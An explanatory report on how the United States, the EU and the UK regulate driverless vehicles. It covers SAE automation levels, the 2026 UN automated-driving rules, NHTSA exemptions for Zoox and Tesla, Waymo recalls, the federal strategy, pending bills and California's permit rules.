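# Policy frameworks for deploying autonomous vehicles in the United States and Europe: permits, roads, liability and national strategies

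## Levels of automation and the division of legal powers

Automated vehicles have computers that can do all of the driving for sustained periods, with no human watching the road. American companies have carried passengers without a driver for several years, and the first such rides in Europe began in September 2026. Before a company can offer these rides, someone has to decide whether the vehicle is safe enough to sell, whether it may use a given city's streets, and who pays when it hits a person. Legislators assigned these decisions when every car had a driver. In the United States and the European Union, they belong to different levels of government, while in the United Kingdom they belong mostly to the central government.

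### Who counts as the driver

Most of the vocabulary comes from SAE International, an engineering standards body. Its *Taxonomy and Definitions for Terms Related to Driving Automation Systems* (J3016, 2021) sorts driving automation into six levels by what the system does and what it leaves to the human.

| Level | SAE's name | The system | The human |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | No Driving Automation | At most warns, or intervenes for a moment | Drives |
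| 1 | Driver Assistance | Steers, or controls speed | Drives |
| 2 | Partial Driving Automation | Steers and controls speed | Supervises all the time |
| 3 | Conditional Driving Automation | Does all the driving within set conditions | May look away, but must take over on request |
| 4 | High Driving Automation | Does all the driving within set conditions and handles its own failures | Has no driving role |
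| 5 | Full Driving Automation | Does the same wherever a human could drive | Has no driving role |

The level belongs to the feature in use at a given moment, so one car can run at Level 2 on a city street and at Level 3 in a motorway queue. Emergency braking and stability control have no level, because they act for a moment and leave the driver's job unchanged. (Regulators and carmakers often call Level 2 systems "driver assistance" too, although SAE gives that name to Level 1.)

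*Levels of Automation*, a guide from the Alliance for Automotive Innovation, the American carmakers' trade group, gives traffic jam assist as an example of Level 2. On a congested freeway, a car with this feature keeps its lane and its distance from the car in front. The person in the driver's seat may have nothing to do for ten minutes, but has to watch the road and be ready to take control at any time, with or without a warning. The online glossary *Driving Automation Definitions* states that "If you're expected to pay attention, you're still driving." A person who is reading a text message when the car fails to register a stopped lorry is therefore still the driver, since SAE defines a "role" by what the design of the system expects of someone, whatever that person actually does.

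Traffic law usually holds the driver responsible for a crash, and at Level 2 there is still a human driver. Waymo, a subsidiary of Google's parent company Alphabet, runs a Level 4 taxi service in Phoenix, and nobody in the car has a driving role. If one of its taxis hits a lorry, there is no inattentive driver to blame, so any claim has to go to the companies that wrote the software, built the car, maintained it or dispatched it.

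Level 3 is awkward because the person in the driver's seat may stop watching the road but must resume driving when the system issues a request. According to *The UN GTR for ADS* (2026), vehicle security company AUTOCRYPT's account of new United Nations rules, such a system must check that the person is ready before handing over control, and must bring the car to a safe state if nobody responds. These engineering requirements still leave much room for dispute over crashes that happen in the seconds between the request and the handover.

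The levels are also weak as a legal tool because the manufacturer in effect picks the level when it decides what the human must do. A system that drives a thousand miles without help is still Level 2 if its maker tells the owner to keep watching. Much of the legal exposure then stays with the owner, at least until a court looks beyond the assigned level.

From Level 3 upwards, the hardware and software that drive the car form an automated driving system (ADS). It steers, controls speed, watches the road, reacts to events, and plans and signals manoeuvres, but choosing the destination is not part of its task. An ADS drives only within its operational design domain, which is the set of roads, speeds, weather and times it was designed for. This domain can be very narrow. The first driverless taxis in Europe, for example, follow a 22 km route in Zagreb, while Waymo covers more than 330 square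 miles around San Francisco. Evidence that a system is safe in one domain is of little use for judging its safety in another.

### The safety case

Regulators have traditionally checked cars with physical tests, such as whether the brakes stop the car within a set distance. No test track can reproduce everything an ADS will meet in traffic, so regulators have turned to the safety case. The law firm Sidley's briefing *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) describes a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a vehicle is safe enough to go on the market. Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026) splits it into claims, arguments and evidence. A claim might be that an automated taxi will stop for a pedestrian who steps out between parked cars at city speeds. The argument would cover how far away the sensors detect a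 person, how quickly the software reacts and what happens if one sensor fails. Simulations, track tests and road trials would supply the evidence.

On 24 June 2026 the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a UN body that sets common vehicle standards, adopted the first global rules for ADSs, which are based on this approach. Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026) reports that a manufacturer must show that its system poses no unreasonable risk and drives at least as safely as a competent human. The manufacturer must also validate its simulations, fit a data recorder and keep reporting on performance after the vehicles enter service. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) adds that auditors must examine the manufacturer's safety management throughout the system's life.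 It lists the United States, the EU, the United Kingdom and China among the supporters.

Sidley points out that the rules set no single pass mark. Manufacturers can therefore argue their case in whatever way suits their technology, which is sensible when the technologies differ so much. But nobody has measured the "competent and careful" driver the rules use as a standard. Crash statistics include drunk and exhausted drivers, so beating the average driver is easier than matching a careful one. Much will depend on how well reviewers can judge a safety case. The FIA, the international federation of motoring clubs, called the rules a beginning in *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* (2026) and warned against treating them as "the definitive validation of this technology".

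### Self-certification and type approval

The UN forum had to write two versions of its rules because its members check vehicles in two different ways. One version is a Global Technical Regulation, which countries copy into their own law and can apply through either system. The other is for countries that use type approval, and an approval in one of them counts in the others. GlobalAutoRegs (2026), a database of vehicle rules, lists this second version as UN Regulation No. 185. Regulation No. 185 covers cars, buses, vans, lorries and some light four-wheelers.

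The United States uses self-certification. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal vehicle safety regulator, sets performance standards. The manufacturer tests its own vehicles in whatever way it judges sufficient, certifies that they comply, and can then sell them without prior government approval. In a paper on automotive technology, NHTSA contrasts this with the "type approval" of many other nations. The law forbids the sale of a vehicle that violates a standard, and NHTSA runs its own compliance tests. The detailed test procedures in the standards exist for that purpose, as NHTSA (2020) restated in a formal notice. When a fault appears later, the agency investigates and can force a recall. Congressional Research Service (2026), a report by Congress's research staff, lists investigations and recalls alongside standard-setting among the agency's main duties.

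NHTSA itself says the standards cover only a relatively small part of a vehicle. A company that adds an ADS to an ordinary car has therefore been able to meet all of them without any federal official assessing how the car drives. But if the company removes the steering wheel, it may need an exemption from standards written for cars that have one.

Under type approval, an authority must approve a vehicle type before the manufacturer can sell it. In the EU, the manufacturer applies to a national approval authority and submits documents and sample vehicles. The authority, or a laboratory it appoints, tests the vehicles and checks the documents. If the type passes, the manufacturer can produce and sell vehicles of that type, each with a certificate stating that it matches the approved type. The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022) sets out the procedure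 for the ADSs of fully automated vehicles; the consolidated text dates from 24 March 2026. If a fault appears later, authorities can demand a repair, order a recall or withdraw the approval. A major software change can also require the manufacturer to return to the authority, which is a real burden for companies that constantly rewrite their driving software.

The American and European systems differ mainly in when the regulator acts, rather than in how strict it is. Under self-certification in the United States, a bad system can stay on the road until NHTSA has enough evidence to act. European type approval requires an authority to review the system first, which can delay a good one because the authority did not write the software. Both systems rely heavily on evidence from the manufacturer, and the UN duty to monitor vehicles in service brings the European model a little closer to the American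 one.

### Three powers in different hands

Approving a vehicle for sale, allowing it to operate without a driver, and deciding who pays for a crash are separate legal powers. A vehicle can therefore be legal to sell but not to operate without a driver.

| Power | United States | European Union | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approving the vehicle | Federal government, through standards and self-certification | EU law; national authorities grant the approvals | Central government; Northern Ireland follows the EU scheme (as of 2021) |
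| Permitting its use on roads | States | Member states | Central government, under Acts of Parliament |
| Assigning liability | Mostly states, through their courts, statutes and insurance rules | EU law for defective products; member states for traffic accidents | Acts of Parliament and the courts |

The American division of powers dates from 1966, when President Lyndon Johnson signed the law that led to NHTSA. Eno Center for Transportation's *A Primer on Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards and AVs* explains that the federal government regulates how manufacturers build cars, while the states handle registration, driver licences, insurance, liability and road upkeep. An automated driving system (ADS) does not fit this division neatly because it is both part of the car and its driver. When a state asks a company to show how its software handles a junction, it could be examining a driver,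 which is a state power, or regulating vehicle design, which is a federal one. NHTSA's 2017 guidance, *Automated Driving Systems 2.0 Best Practices for State Legislatures*, "strongly encourages" states to leave the regulation of design and performance to the federal government alone. The guidance does not bind the states, and only preemption, the displacement of state law by federal law, would do so.

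In Europe, the EU and its member states divide the legal powers between them. The EU has legislated so extensively on vehicle standards that it alone has the power to take a position on them at the UN, according to a 2026 Council of the EU paper. Member states still make their own traffic law. Popa (2026), in *Europe's first truly driverless robotaxi is running in Croatia, on Chinese software*, reports that Croatia cleared the Zagreb robotaxis under its own rules and that such permission is valid only in the country that grants it; EU-wide approval is subject to an annual cap. On 8 June 2026, 17 transport ministers promised common approval principles and coordinated permits for cross-border testing (Travel Tomorrow, 2026), but their declaration was political and changed no country's law.

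Negligence is a failure to take reasonable care, and an injured person who relies on it must prove that failure. Strict liability requires someone to pay for harm without proof of fault. Product liability is a producer's duty to compensate people harmed by a defective product. A driver who was reading a text message is easy to sue for negligence. A claim involving a Waymo taxi is harder, because the claimant may need to find a careless decision inside a company or a defect in its software. In some European countries the victim doesn't need to find either, because the vehicle's keeper, the person or company that runs it, must pay regardless of fault.

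### The treaties that required a driver

National traffic laws operate under two treaties, the 1949 Geneva Convention on Road Traffic and the 1968 Vienna Convention. Both were written with human drivers in mind and require every moving vehicle to have a driver. They also require drivers to be able to control their vehicles, or guide their animals, at all times. The United States is a party only to the Geneva Convention. Most EU states are parties to the Vienna Convention, as is the United Kingdom, which ratified it in 2018.

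Article 34bis of the Vienna Convention treats the driver requirement as met while a vehicle is using an ADS, on two conditions. According to the text in the Foreign, Commonwealth and Development Office's *Proposal of Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34 BIS* (2021), the ADS must comply with domestic technical rules and any applicable international ones, and with domestic law on its operation. The article applies only within the country whose rules the vehicle satisfies. Under the treaty's procedure, the amendment would pass unless a third of the parties objected within a year. It took effect on 14 July 2022, according to Verdragenbank's *Amendment to Article 1 and new Article 34bis of 1968 Convention*, an entry in the Dutch treaty register.

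In the British government's view, the amendment changed very little. The Department for Transport's *Explanatory Memorandum on the Proposal of Amendment to Article 1* (2021) argues that both conventions were already flexible enough for automated vehicles and that the amendment merely clarifies this. It also mentions that the parties to the Geneva Convention had not pressed for a similar change. The United Kingdom had helped to lead the drafting and was already preparing its own law, so it had reason to play down any earlier obstacle. For a more cautious government, the article removed an objection that opponents could have raised against any driverless service.

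Article 34bis does not make the ADS a driver, however, or assign a driver's duties, such as stopping after a crash, to anyone. Each country has to decide who takes on those duties. The United Nations meeting timetable *Group of Experts on Drafting a New Legal Instrument* (2025) shows that experts were still working on a separate agreement about automated vehicles in traffic in December 2025.

### Where driverless services run

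Waymo dominates the American market. *Waymo plans to quintuple its fleet* (DiMauro, 2026) reports that the company had about 4,000 vehicles in October 2026 and plans to have 20,000 by the end of 2027. *Waymo Plans To Have 20,000 Cars By The End Of 2027* (Stumpf, 2026) gives an interim target of 8,000 by the end of 2026, which would mean doubling the fleet in about ten weeks. Waymo was operating in 15 metropolitan areas in October, according to *Waymo Plans to Increase Its Robotaxi Fleet Fivefold* (Herger, 2026). Most of its cars are in a few cities. Bloomberg figures reproduced on 1 September in *4 Million Trips Per Month?* (Herger, 2026) show more than 1,200 in San Francisco, more than 900 in Los Angeles and more than 500 in Phoenix, compared with a few dozen each in Denver, San Diego, Tampa and San Antonio.

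Herger's guess of four million rides a month across all cities looks too high. California's regulator counted a record 1,528,823 driverless Waymo rides in the state in September, according to *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026). California has over half the fleet, so the same rate of use elsewhere would give a national total of a little under three million. Waymo drives nearly half of its California miles without a passenger.

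Tesla is some way behind. In September it announced that, by its own count, its taxis had driven more than one million miles without a safety monitor in the car, up from 380,000 in late July (James, 2026, *Tesla Robotaxi fleet hits one million*).

Europe is at a much earlier stage. The Croatian company Verne and its Chinese partner Pony.ai started a commercial service in Zagreb in April 2026 with trained operators on board. Travel Tomorrow put the fleet at ten cars in June. By 11 September, some rides booked through Uber had nobody in the driver's seat, though the companies still called them test rides in their press release. Verne and Pony.ai want more than 2,000 vehicles on European roads. Euronews' *From Madrid to Zagreb, Europe's autonomous vehicles are multiplying* (2026) also mentions driverless lorries running between warehouses of the supermarket chain Lidl.

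As of June, companies had also planned trials in London, Madrid, Munich, Luxembourg and Switzerland. Travel Tomorrow cites Hervé de Tréglodé, an industry specialist who expected commercial services in London and Madrid by 2027. He also expected a dispute over where the cars should run, because operators want to serve profitable city centres and local authorities would rather have the cars in suburbs and villages with poor public transport.

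## The United States federal government: safety standards, exemptions and the 2026 national strategy

Tesla and Amazon's subsidiary Zoox have each built a taxi without a steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. The federal safety standards were not written for such vehicles. The federal government has exempted Zoox, opened an investigation into Tesla and begun to rewrite the standards. It also has to deal with cars that drive past stopped school buses even though they meet every standard.

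### Cars without a steering wheel

The Federal Motor Vehicle Safety Standards don't require a steering wheel, though some of the rules refer to one indirectly, as Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, said in an interview for Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026). Standard No. 135 does require a brake pedal, and other standards cover mirrors, wipers and windscreen defrosters, which help a human see the road.

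The rules on equipment that serves a driver, such as mirrors, can be read as applying to every car or only to cars that a person can drive. Zoox took the second view in 2022 and self-certified its taxi. NHTSA opened an investigation, and the two sides disagreed for about two years before Zoox agreed to seek an exemption, according to Axios' *Tesla's Cybercab triggers regulatory game of chicken* (2026). In a letter to the agency, Zoox maintained that it had relied on "a reasonable and logical reading" of the standards, but acknowledged that NHTSA considered hand and foot controls, wipers and mirrors compulsory.

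In August 2025 NHTSA gave Zoox a more limited permission, the first demonstration exemption the agency had issued for an American-built automated vehicle. The exemption covered only the vehicles on an attached list, and NHTSA barred Zoox from using them for paid rides.

### The Part 555 exemption

To charge passengers, Zoox needed an exemption under Part 555 of the federal vehicle regulations. An applicant must first show one of four things:

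- compliance would cause it substantial economic hardship
- the exemption would help it develop or test a new safety feature
- the exemption would help it develop or test a low-emission vehicle
- compliance would prevent it from selling a vehicle that is at least as safe overall as a compliant one

NHTSA must also find that the exemption serves the public interest and the aims of federal vehicle safety law. A small manufacturer that applies on grounds of hardship can get an exemption for up to three years. On the other grounds, an exemption lasts up to two years and covers at most 2,500 vehicles in any 12 months.

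Zoox chose the overall-safety ground (Federal Register, *Zoox-Receipt of Application for Temporary Exemption From Various Requirements*, 2026), which lets a manufacturer argue for the safety of the whole car instead of addressing each missing part separately. Missing wipers would normally make a car more dangerous in the rain, but they may make no difference if no human ever looks through the windscreen to drive. The manufacturer still has to show that the sensors work in the rain. NHTSA therefore has to consider how well the ADS drives, even though no federal standard covers this.

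Zoox applied on 22 August 2025 for exemptions from parts of eight standards. NHTSA asked for more information about the vehicle's design, automated driving system and operations, then published the application in March 2026. It received 120 comments during the 30-day comment period. Zoox had claimed confidentiality for parts of its evidence, so the public saw only a redacted file and could not fully check the claim that the car was as safe as a compliant one.

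The exemption runs from 31 July 2026 to 31 July 2028 and lets Zoox deploy up to 2,500 vehicles a year, or 5,000 in all. As a condition, NHTSA (2026) requires "enhanced oversight", under which it issues "Operational Authorizations" that it can update and expand as the technology matures. The agency had said in March that it could set terms for the whole life of the vehicles and change operational terms by public letter. NHTSA can therefore control the details of a Zoox service much more closely than those of a Waymo service, because Waymo's cars have the controls that the standards require and so need no exemption.

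Motor1's *Zoox Can Start Charging For Steering Wheel-Free Robotaxis In Las Vegas* gave 10 August as the earliest date for paid rides in Las Vegas. Even with the federal exemption, Zoox had to meet state requirements for paid rides, because states decide who may run a taxi service. Smart Cities Dive reported that the company was still working with regulators in Nevada and California to do so.

The cap matters more now that driverless fleets are larger. A competitor that can add only 2,500 vehicles a year cannot keep up with Waymo's planned expansion, however safe its vehicles are. The cap does limit how many vehicles are on the road if NHTSA exempts a model that proves unsafe. But it applies only to vehicles that don't meet a federal safety standard, and a missing brake pedal is little indication of how well the software drives.

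When NHTSA approved Zoox's exemption, it also made exemptions easier to get. Its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*, included an interim rule that lets the agency exempt vehicles built before the exemption takes effect, which helps companies that already have test fleets. NHTSA was also reviewing an application from Robomart for a low-speed vehicle with no human driver on board.

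### Tesla's challenge and the new standards

Tesla has revived the argument that Zoox abandoned. On 3 September 2026 it began carrying passengers in Austin in a small number of Cybercabs, which have no steering wheel, pedals or mirrors. Tesla had certified them as compliant with every federal standard. The same day, NHTSA opened an investigation covering an estimated 1,000 vehicles. According to NHTSA's *Tesla Cybercab FMVSS Certification* (2026), the agency wants to know how far that certification relied on treating some standards as inapplicable.

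If Tesla's reading is right, it can build as many Cybercabs as it likes. Axios points out that the company's plans depend on making millions of them, which no exemption would allow. NHTSA's earlier position on Zoox's vehicle suggests that Tesla has a weak case under the present rules. But the agency is already changing those rules, and Tesla may only need the dispute to last until the new ones are finished. When NHTSA announced the investigation, it stated that "existing standards remain in force" until then.

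In June 2026 the Transportation Department proposed dropping the brake pedal requirement for cars with higher levels of automation, according to Law360's *NHTSA Floats Rule Nixing Brake Pedals In Autonomous Vehicles*. Morrison told Claims Journal that for vehicles no human will ever drive, the agency wants to keep the performance requirements and remove the design requirements. These cars would still have to brake as well as before, but they would not need a pedal.

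The brake proposal is one of several. The table compares the standards in Zoox's exemption with the revisions that NHTSA listed on 30 July 2026.

| Standard | Subject | NHTSA's revision |
|---|---|---|
| 103 | Windscreen defrosting and defogging | Proposed |
| 104 | Windscreen wiping and washing | Proposed |
| 108 | Lamps and reflectors | Announced |
| 111 | Rear visibility | Announced |
| 135 | Brakes | Proposed |
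| 201 | Protection of occupants inside the car | Announced, for sun visors and warning labels |
| 205 | Window glass | None listed |
| 208 | Protection of occupants in a crash | Announced, for sun visors and warning labels |

NHTSA expects that individual exemptions "may no longer be necessary" once it finishes this work. Zoox may still need one, because its exemption also covers the glass standard. For most designs, though, the revisions would remove both the need for an exemption and the annual cap that comes with it. They would also remove the special conditions, which are currently NHTSA's only way to approve a driverless service in advance.

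The planned competence standard could fill some of that gap. NHTSA intends to ask the public and the industry which "behavioral competencies" an ADS should have, then devise tests to measure them. Morrison wants manufacturers to know with certainty whether a vehicle passes. Federal law requires this objectivity, which is easy enough to provide for brakes, because an engineer can measure stopping distance, but much harder for a task like merging into heavy traffic. A fixed test could reward a company for tuning its software to the test, while a vague one would leave manufacturers unsure whether their vehicles comply. The United Nations rules avoid this problem by using a safety case with no single pass mark, an option that isn't available to an American standard of the usual kind.

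NHTSA is putting $5 million into a three-year consortium with an affiliate of SAE International to gather data for the standard. Morrison hopes to finish the standard before President Trump's term ends in January 2029, about six months before the consortium is due to end. The next formal step is a request for comments, which comes before a proposed rule. NHTSA requested comments on a framework for ADS safety once before, in December 2020, but that did not lead to a competence standard.

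### Crash reports and recalls

For now, federal oversight of how automated vehicles drive happens mostly after they reach the road. It depends heavily on Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires companies to report crashes involving an ADS or a Level 2 system. Before the order, NHTSA often learned of a crash from the news or a complaint.

The agency amended the order in 2025 as part of a framework to speed up deployment. Companies would "spend less time on unnecessary process", according to the announcement carried by Future Transport News. They now have five days, up from one, to report a serious crash. They don't have to report an ADS crash with only minor damage unless the damage is likely to exceed $1,000, and they no longer have to report a Level 2 crash merely because a vehicle had to be towed. The extra days probably matter little, since investigations take months. The Level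 2 change is more of a loss because researchers will have fewer crashes to study. The order also doesn't collect the miles each fleet has driven, so researchers cannot tell from the reports alone which system crashes least often.

NHTSA can act on a safety defect even when a vehicle meets every standard. Its investigators usually start with a preliminary evaluation, which can lead to a longer engineering analysis and a request for a recall. Most manufacturers recall their vehicles before the agency orders them to. An ADS recall is often a software update that may not require a trip to a workshop.

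Waymo's school-bus recall shows how this works. American drivers must stop when a school bus puts out its stop arm and flashes its red lights, because children may be crossing. In September 2025 a video showed a Waymo taxi driving around a stopped bus in Atlanta, and NHTSA opened a preliminary evaluation the following month. The school district in Austin then reported 19 illegal passes by Waymo cars since the school year began. Waymo updated its software in November and formally recalled about 3,000 vehicles in December. However, by the district's count, at least five of the 19 passes happened after Waymo said it had made changes, and the district reported more after the recall. In January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents but cannot order recalls, opened its own inquiry.

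Waymo did not have to file crash reports for those passes, because its cars hit nobody. NHTSA learned how common they were largely because Austin's school buses carry cameras. Waymo could install the update on its whole fleet within days, but only more encounters with school buses could show whether it worked. A recall of a faulty airbag is easier to judge, because a mechanic installs a replacement that engineers have already tested.

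Waymo had problems with construction zones as well as school buses. Claims Journal reported in July 2026 that the company had recently recalled thousands of vehicles and suspended its freeway service after cars drove through construction zones at speed.

### The letter on emergency scenes

On 8 July 2026 NHTSA wrote to the developers of driverless systems that it had found "a clear pattern of driverless AVs interfering with law enforcement and other first responders", another failure that crash reports can easily miss. *Green Lights and Red Flags* (Fischer, 2026) describes cars that drove into active emergency scenes, blocked ambulances and firefighters, or failed to respond to flares, smoke and traffic cones. Morrison told Claims Journal that emergency crews don't bring extra people to move a stranded car.

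NHTSA called the problem a "functional insufficiency" rather than a series of rare accidents, but its letter did not name any company or set a standard. The agency told developers to bring solutions to meetings by the end of July and warned that it would use its enforcement powers against those that failed to act. The recalls show that it can use these powers, but without a standard for behaviour at emergency scenes, it would have to build a defect case against each company separately.

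Kevin Mullin, a Democratic congressman from California, introduced a bill to turn these demands into law. Operators would have to run a 24-hour hotline and answer calls within 30 seconds. Officials could close an area to automated vehicles for up to 72 hours, and companies would have two minutes to comply. That limit is strict, but a fire crew can't wait much longer for a car to move. NHTSA would have two years to write minimum performance standards. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief backed the bill.

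### "America Leads"

The U.S. Department of Transportation published its national strategy for automated vehicles, *America Leads* (2026), on 3 September 2026, the day the Cybercab began carrying passengers in Austin. The strategy focuses on fiscal years 2026 to 2030. *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles* (Fischer, 2026) explains that it creates no binding obligations. Companies can use it as a guide to the rules the department intends to write.

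It has four goals:

- **Prioritize Safety.** The department will keep investigating defects, ordering recalls and collecting crash reports, and will develop the competence standard.
- **Provide Regulatory Certainty.** It will revise rules that assume a human driver and process exemptions faster.
- **Promote American Innovation.** It will support commercial passenger and freight services at home and seek recognition abroad for self-certification.
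- **Facilitate Interoperable Corridors.** It will bring states together to share road data, though it expects automated vehicles to cope with existing roads.

Much of the detail concerns work that had already begun. The Federal Motor Carrier Safety Administration (FMCSA), which regulates trucking companies, is drafting changes to its rules for automated lorries and buses. Another agency has asked for comments on automated transport of hazardous materials. NHTSA is updating its voluntary guidance to cover remote operation, software updates and emergency crews. The department had awarded $25 million in March for research on automated vehicles in rural areas.

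The strategy replaces a series of policy documents that began under President Obama. The *Federal Automated Vehicles Policy* of 2016 asked companies for a safety assessment covering 15 areas and raised the possibility of federal approval before sale. In 2017 the Trump administration's *A Vision for Safety* reduced the list to 12 areas, stressed that the assessments were voluntary and dropped the idea of prior approval. A 2018 document extended the policy to lorries and public transport. A 2020 document set out principles for the whole federal government, and a plan in January 2021 described how the Transportation Department would apply them.

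None of these documents bound companies either. The main difference in 2026 is that the department has done more, including approving a commercial exemption and starting to revise several standards. The competence standard also goes well beyond a voluntary assessment, because manufacturers would have to certify that they meet it. The department still refuses to require approval before sale, as it has since 2017.

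The U.S. Department of Transportation blamed the Biden administration for years of "inaction" in its announcement, *Trump's Transportation Secretary Sean P. Duffy Unveils New National AV Strategy*. This is only partly fair. The Biden administration did little to help vehicles without manual controls onto the market, but it issued the crash-reporting order in June 2021, and the new strategy relies on that order.

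The strategy does not change the powers of the states. Fischer notes that federal and state responsibilities may increasingly overlap, because when an automated vehicle breaks a state traffic law, the violation can also be evidence of a federal safety defect, as it was with the school buses.

In a letter to Congress on 22 July, Transportation Secretary Sean Duffy nevertheless asked for a voluntary pilot programme "with preemptive authority to avoid a patchwork of State laws". He also asked Congress to lift the caps on deployment and make safety management systems mandatory. The strategy could not make any of these changes, because only Congress can change the cap or give the department new powers to override state law.

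### The bills in Congress

Under existing law, a state cannot set its own standard for an aspect of vehicle performance that a federal standard already covers. No federal standard covers how well an ADS drives, so state rules on this have little to conflict with. NHTSA's competence standard would prevent states from setting their own standards for it without a new act of Congress, but it is probably years away.

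The SELF DRIVE Act (H.R. 7390) would move faster. As drafted in early 2026, it would require manufacturers to prepare a safety case, raise the exemption cap from 2,500 to 90,000 vehicles a year and prevent states from regulating the performance of an ADS. States would keep their traditional powers, such as those over licensing and insurance. A subcommittee of the House Energy and Commerce Committee considered the bill, but the full committee had not reached bipartisan agreement by June. Peters, Fischer and Little (2026) report in *House Passes Autonomous Vehicles Framework for Commercial Motor Vehicles* that the committee left major provisions on automated vehicles out of its other car safety bill.

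The BUILD America 250 Act (H.R. 8870), a five-year, $580 billion transport funding bill, made more progress. The House Transportation and Infrastructure Committee approved it by 62 votes to 2 on 22 May 2026. One part of the bill covers automated lorries, buses and other commercial vehicles, but most robotaxis are too small to be included.

The bill would give the Transportation Department two years to write a safety standard based on a safety case. A manufacturer would have to argue, with evidence, that its vehicle is at least as safe as one with a human driver, and then certify this itself. Sidley's *The BUILD America 250 Act* calls this a new form of federal vehicle regulation and raises the question of how regulators would judge whether a safety case is good enough. This matters especially under self-certification, because no authority would have to accept the argument before the lorry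 went into service. The federal government could also end up using objective tests for automated cars and safety cases for automated lorries, even if both use the same company's software.

The bill would also allow driverless lorries to use flashing beacons on the cab when stopped. A stopped lorry must currently have warning devices on the road around it, normally triangles, and a driverless lorry has nobody to set them out. Remote drivers and assistants would need commercial licences and would have to work in the United States. School buses and vehicles carrying hazardous materials would still need a human operator on board. At Levels 4 and 5, the manufacturer would normally take on the legal duties of a driver while the vehicle is operating.

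BUILD America 250 would displace much less state law than the SELF DRIVE Act. The Department of Transportation can already override a state rule on commercial vehicle safety that is stricter than the federal one, if the rule has no safety benefit, is incompatible with federal regulation or unreasonably burdens interstate commerce. The bill would confirm that this power covers automated vehicles. FMCSA would have to decide each case in an administrative proceeding, and a trucking company could not itself use the provision to challenge a state rule in court.

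FMCSA has rarely used the power. In 2018 it overrode California's rules on meal and rest breaks for commercial drivers, and a federal appeals court upheld the decision. But the court deferred to the agency's interpretation of the law under a doctrine that the Supreme Court has since abandoned, so a future attempt to override a state ban on driverless lorries would be harder to defend in court.

### Who wants federal rules

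Companies object to having to follow different rules in each state. This is a bigger problem for lorries than for taxis, which can stay within one city. Aurora's driverless lorries, for example, run between Fort Worth and Phoenix, normally crossing Texas, New Mexico and Arizona. If one state on the route required a human in the cab, Aurora would lose much of the benefit of automation on the whole trip. The members of the Autonomous Vehicle Industry Association include Aurora, Waymo, Zoox, Ford and UPS, so a national framework matters to carmakers and freight companies as well as software developers. Lockridge (2026), writing for the trucking industry, thought that the national strategy could help remove some obstacles to interstate services.

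States have their own reasons to keep control, since their police and fire crews deal with stranded vehicles and their residents share the road with them. *Autonomous truck deployment prompts pushback as states write rules* (Chenoweth, 2026) describes public wariness and litigation as driverless lorries move from testing to regular service. Supporters of state regulation can also point to the school buses in Austin, where a local authority gathered much of the evidence. If Congress stopped states from regulating performance before NHTSA had a standard in place, nobody would be setting detailed rules for how these vehicles drive. The case for preemption will be much stronger once a federal standard can replace the state ones.

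Safety groups say that BUILD America 250 would weaken truck safety standards and allow a rapid rollout of untested vehicles (Wilson, 2026, *Petitions Push Democrats to Ditch Dangerous New Transportation Bill*). "Untested" is too strong, given the evidence that a safety case would require. But the department would have two years to write the standard, and Aurora planned to have about 200 driverless lorries by the end of 2026, possibly before the standard is finished. Wilson also cites a Georgetown Climate Center projection of more than 1,050 additional road deaths a year under the bill. That projection covers all of the bill's transport policies, so it does not isolate the danger from automation.

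Sidley raises the opposite concern about the rule for school buses and hazardous materials. If a manufacturer has shown that its system is at least as safe as a human driver, keeping a human on board might make these vehicles less safe than they could be. This holds only if the person also drives, because an adult on a school bus can help children evacuate or deal with a medical emergency while the ADS drives.

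### After the midterm elections

Neither bill had become law by early December 2026. Leaders in Congress had hoped to replace the existing transport funding law before it was due to expire on 30 September. Roads & Bridges' *Senate Passes Stopgap Transportation Extension, Pushing IIJA Deadline to December* reports that the Senate instead voted 90–6 on 8 August to extend the law to 11 December, which also needed the House's approval. The extension keeps highway and transit programmes running but does not include the BUILD America 250 rules for automated vehicles.

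Democrats then won control of Congress in the November elections. Transportation for America, a group that campaigns for safer streets and better public transport, launched a petition to abandon the bill. *Bury the BUILD Act and start over in 2027* (Davis, 2026) argues that the new Congress should not begin with legislation written partly by members who are leaving. But Rick Larsen, the Democrat likely to lead the House transport committee, said in November that he would not start from scratch because there wasn't enough time. Unless the current Congress passes both bills before it ends on 3 January 2027, they will lapse, so the trucking rules will probably have to return in a new bill.

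## California and Texas: two state systems for permitting driverless services

To start charging for driverless rides in San Francisco, a company needs permits from two state agencies, and its cars must first complete at least 100,000 miles of testing. In Austin it needs an ordinary ride-hailing permit and a state authorisation for driverless vehicles. The authorisation is free, never expires and doesn't depend on any test results. Neither city can refuse the service. Both states tightened their rules in 2026, but California still requires a company to prove more than Texas does before removing the driver.

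### California's permits

California's legislature allowed testing on public roads in 2012. The state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) wrote rules for tests with a safety driver in 2014 and for driverless vehicles in 2018. It grants separate permits for testing with a safety driver, testing without one, and deployment, which means offering the vehicles to the public. According to the California Assembly Transportation Committee's *Overview of the Department of Motor Vehicle's April 2026 Autonomous Vehicle Regulations* (2026), 36 companies had permission to test with a safety driver in June 2026, and six had received a permit to test without one. Only three had received permission to deploy without a driver, and one, Cruise, had lost it.

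California's DMV adopted new rules on 28 April 2026 that require manufacturers of autonomous cars to complete 50,000 test miles with a safety driver and another 50,000 without one before applying for deployment (California DMV, *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit*, 2026). The old rules set no mileage. The new requirement isn't very demanding, since 50 cars driving 100 miles a day would finish each stage in ten days. Americans drive roughly 80 million miles for every road death, so 50,000 miles without a serious crash is weak evidence that a system is safer than a human driver, though the requirement can weed out systems that fail often.

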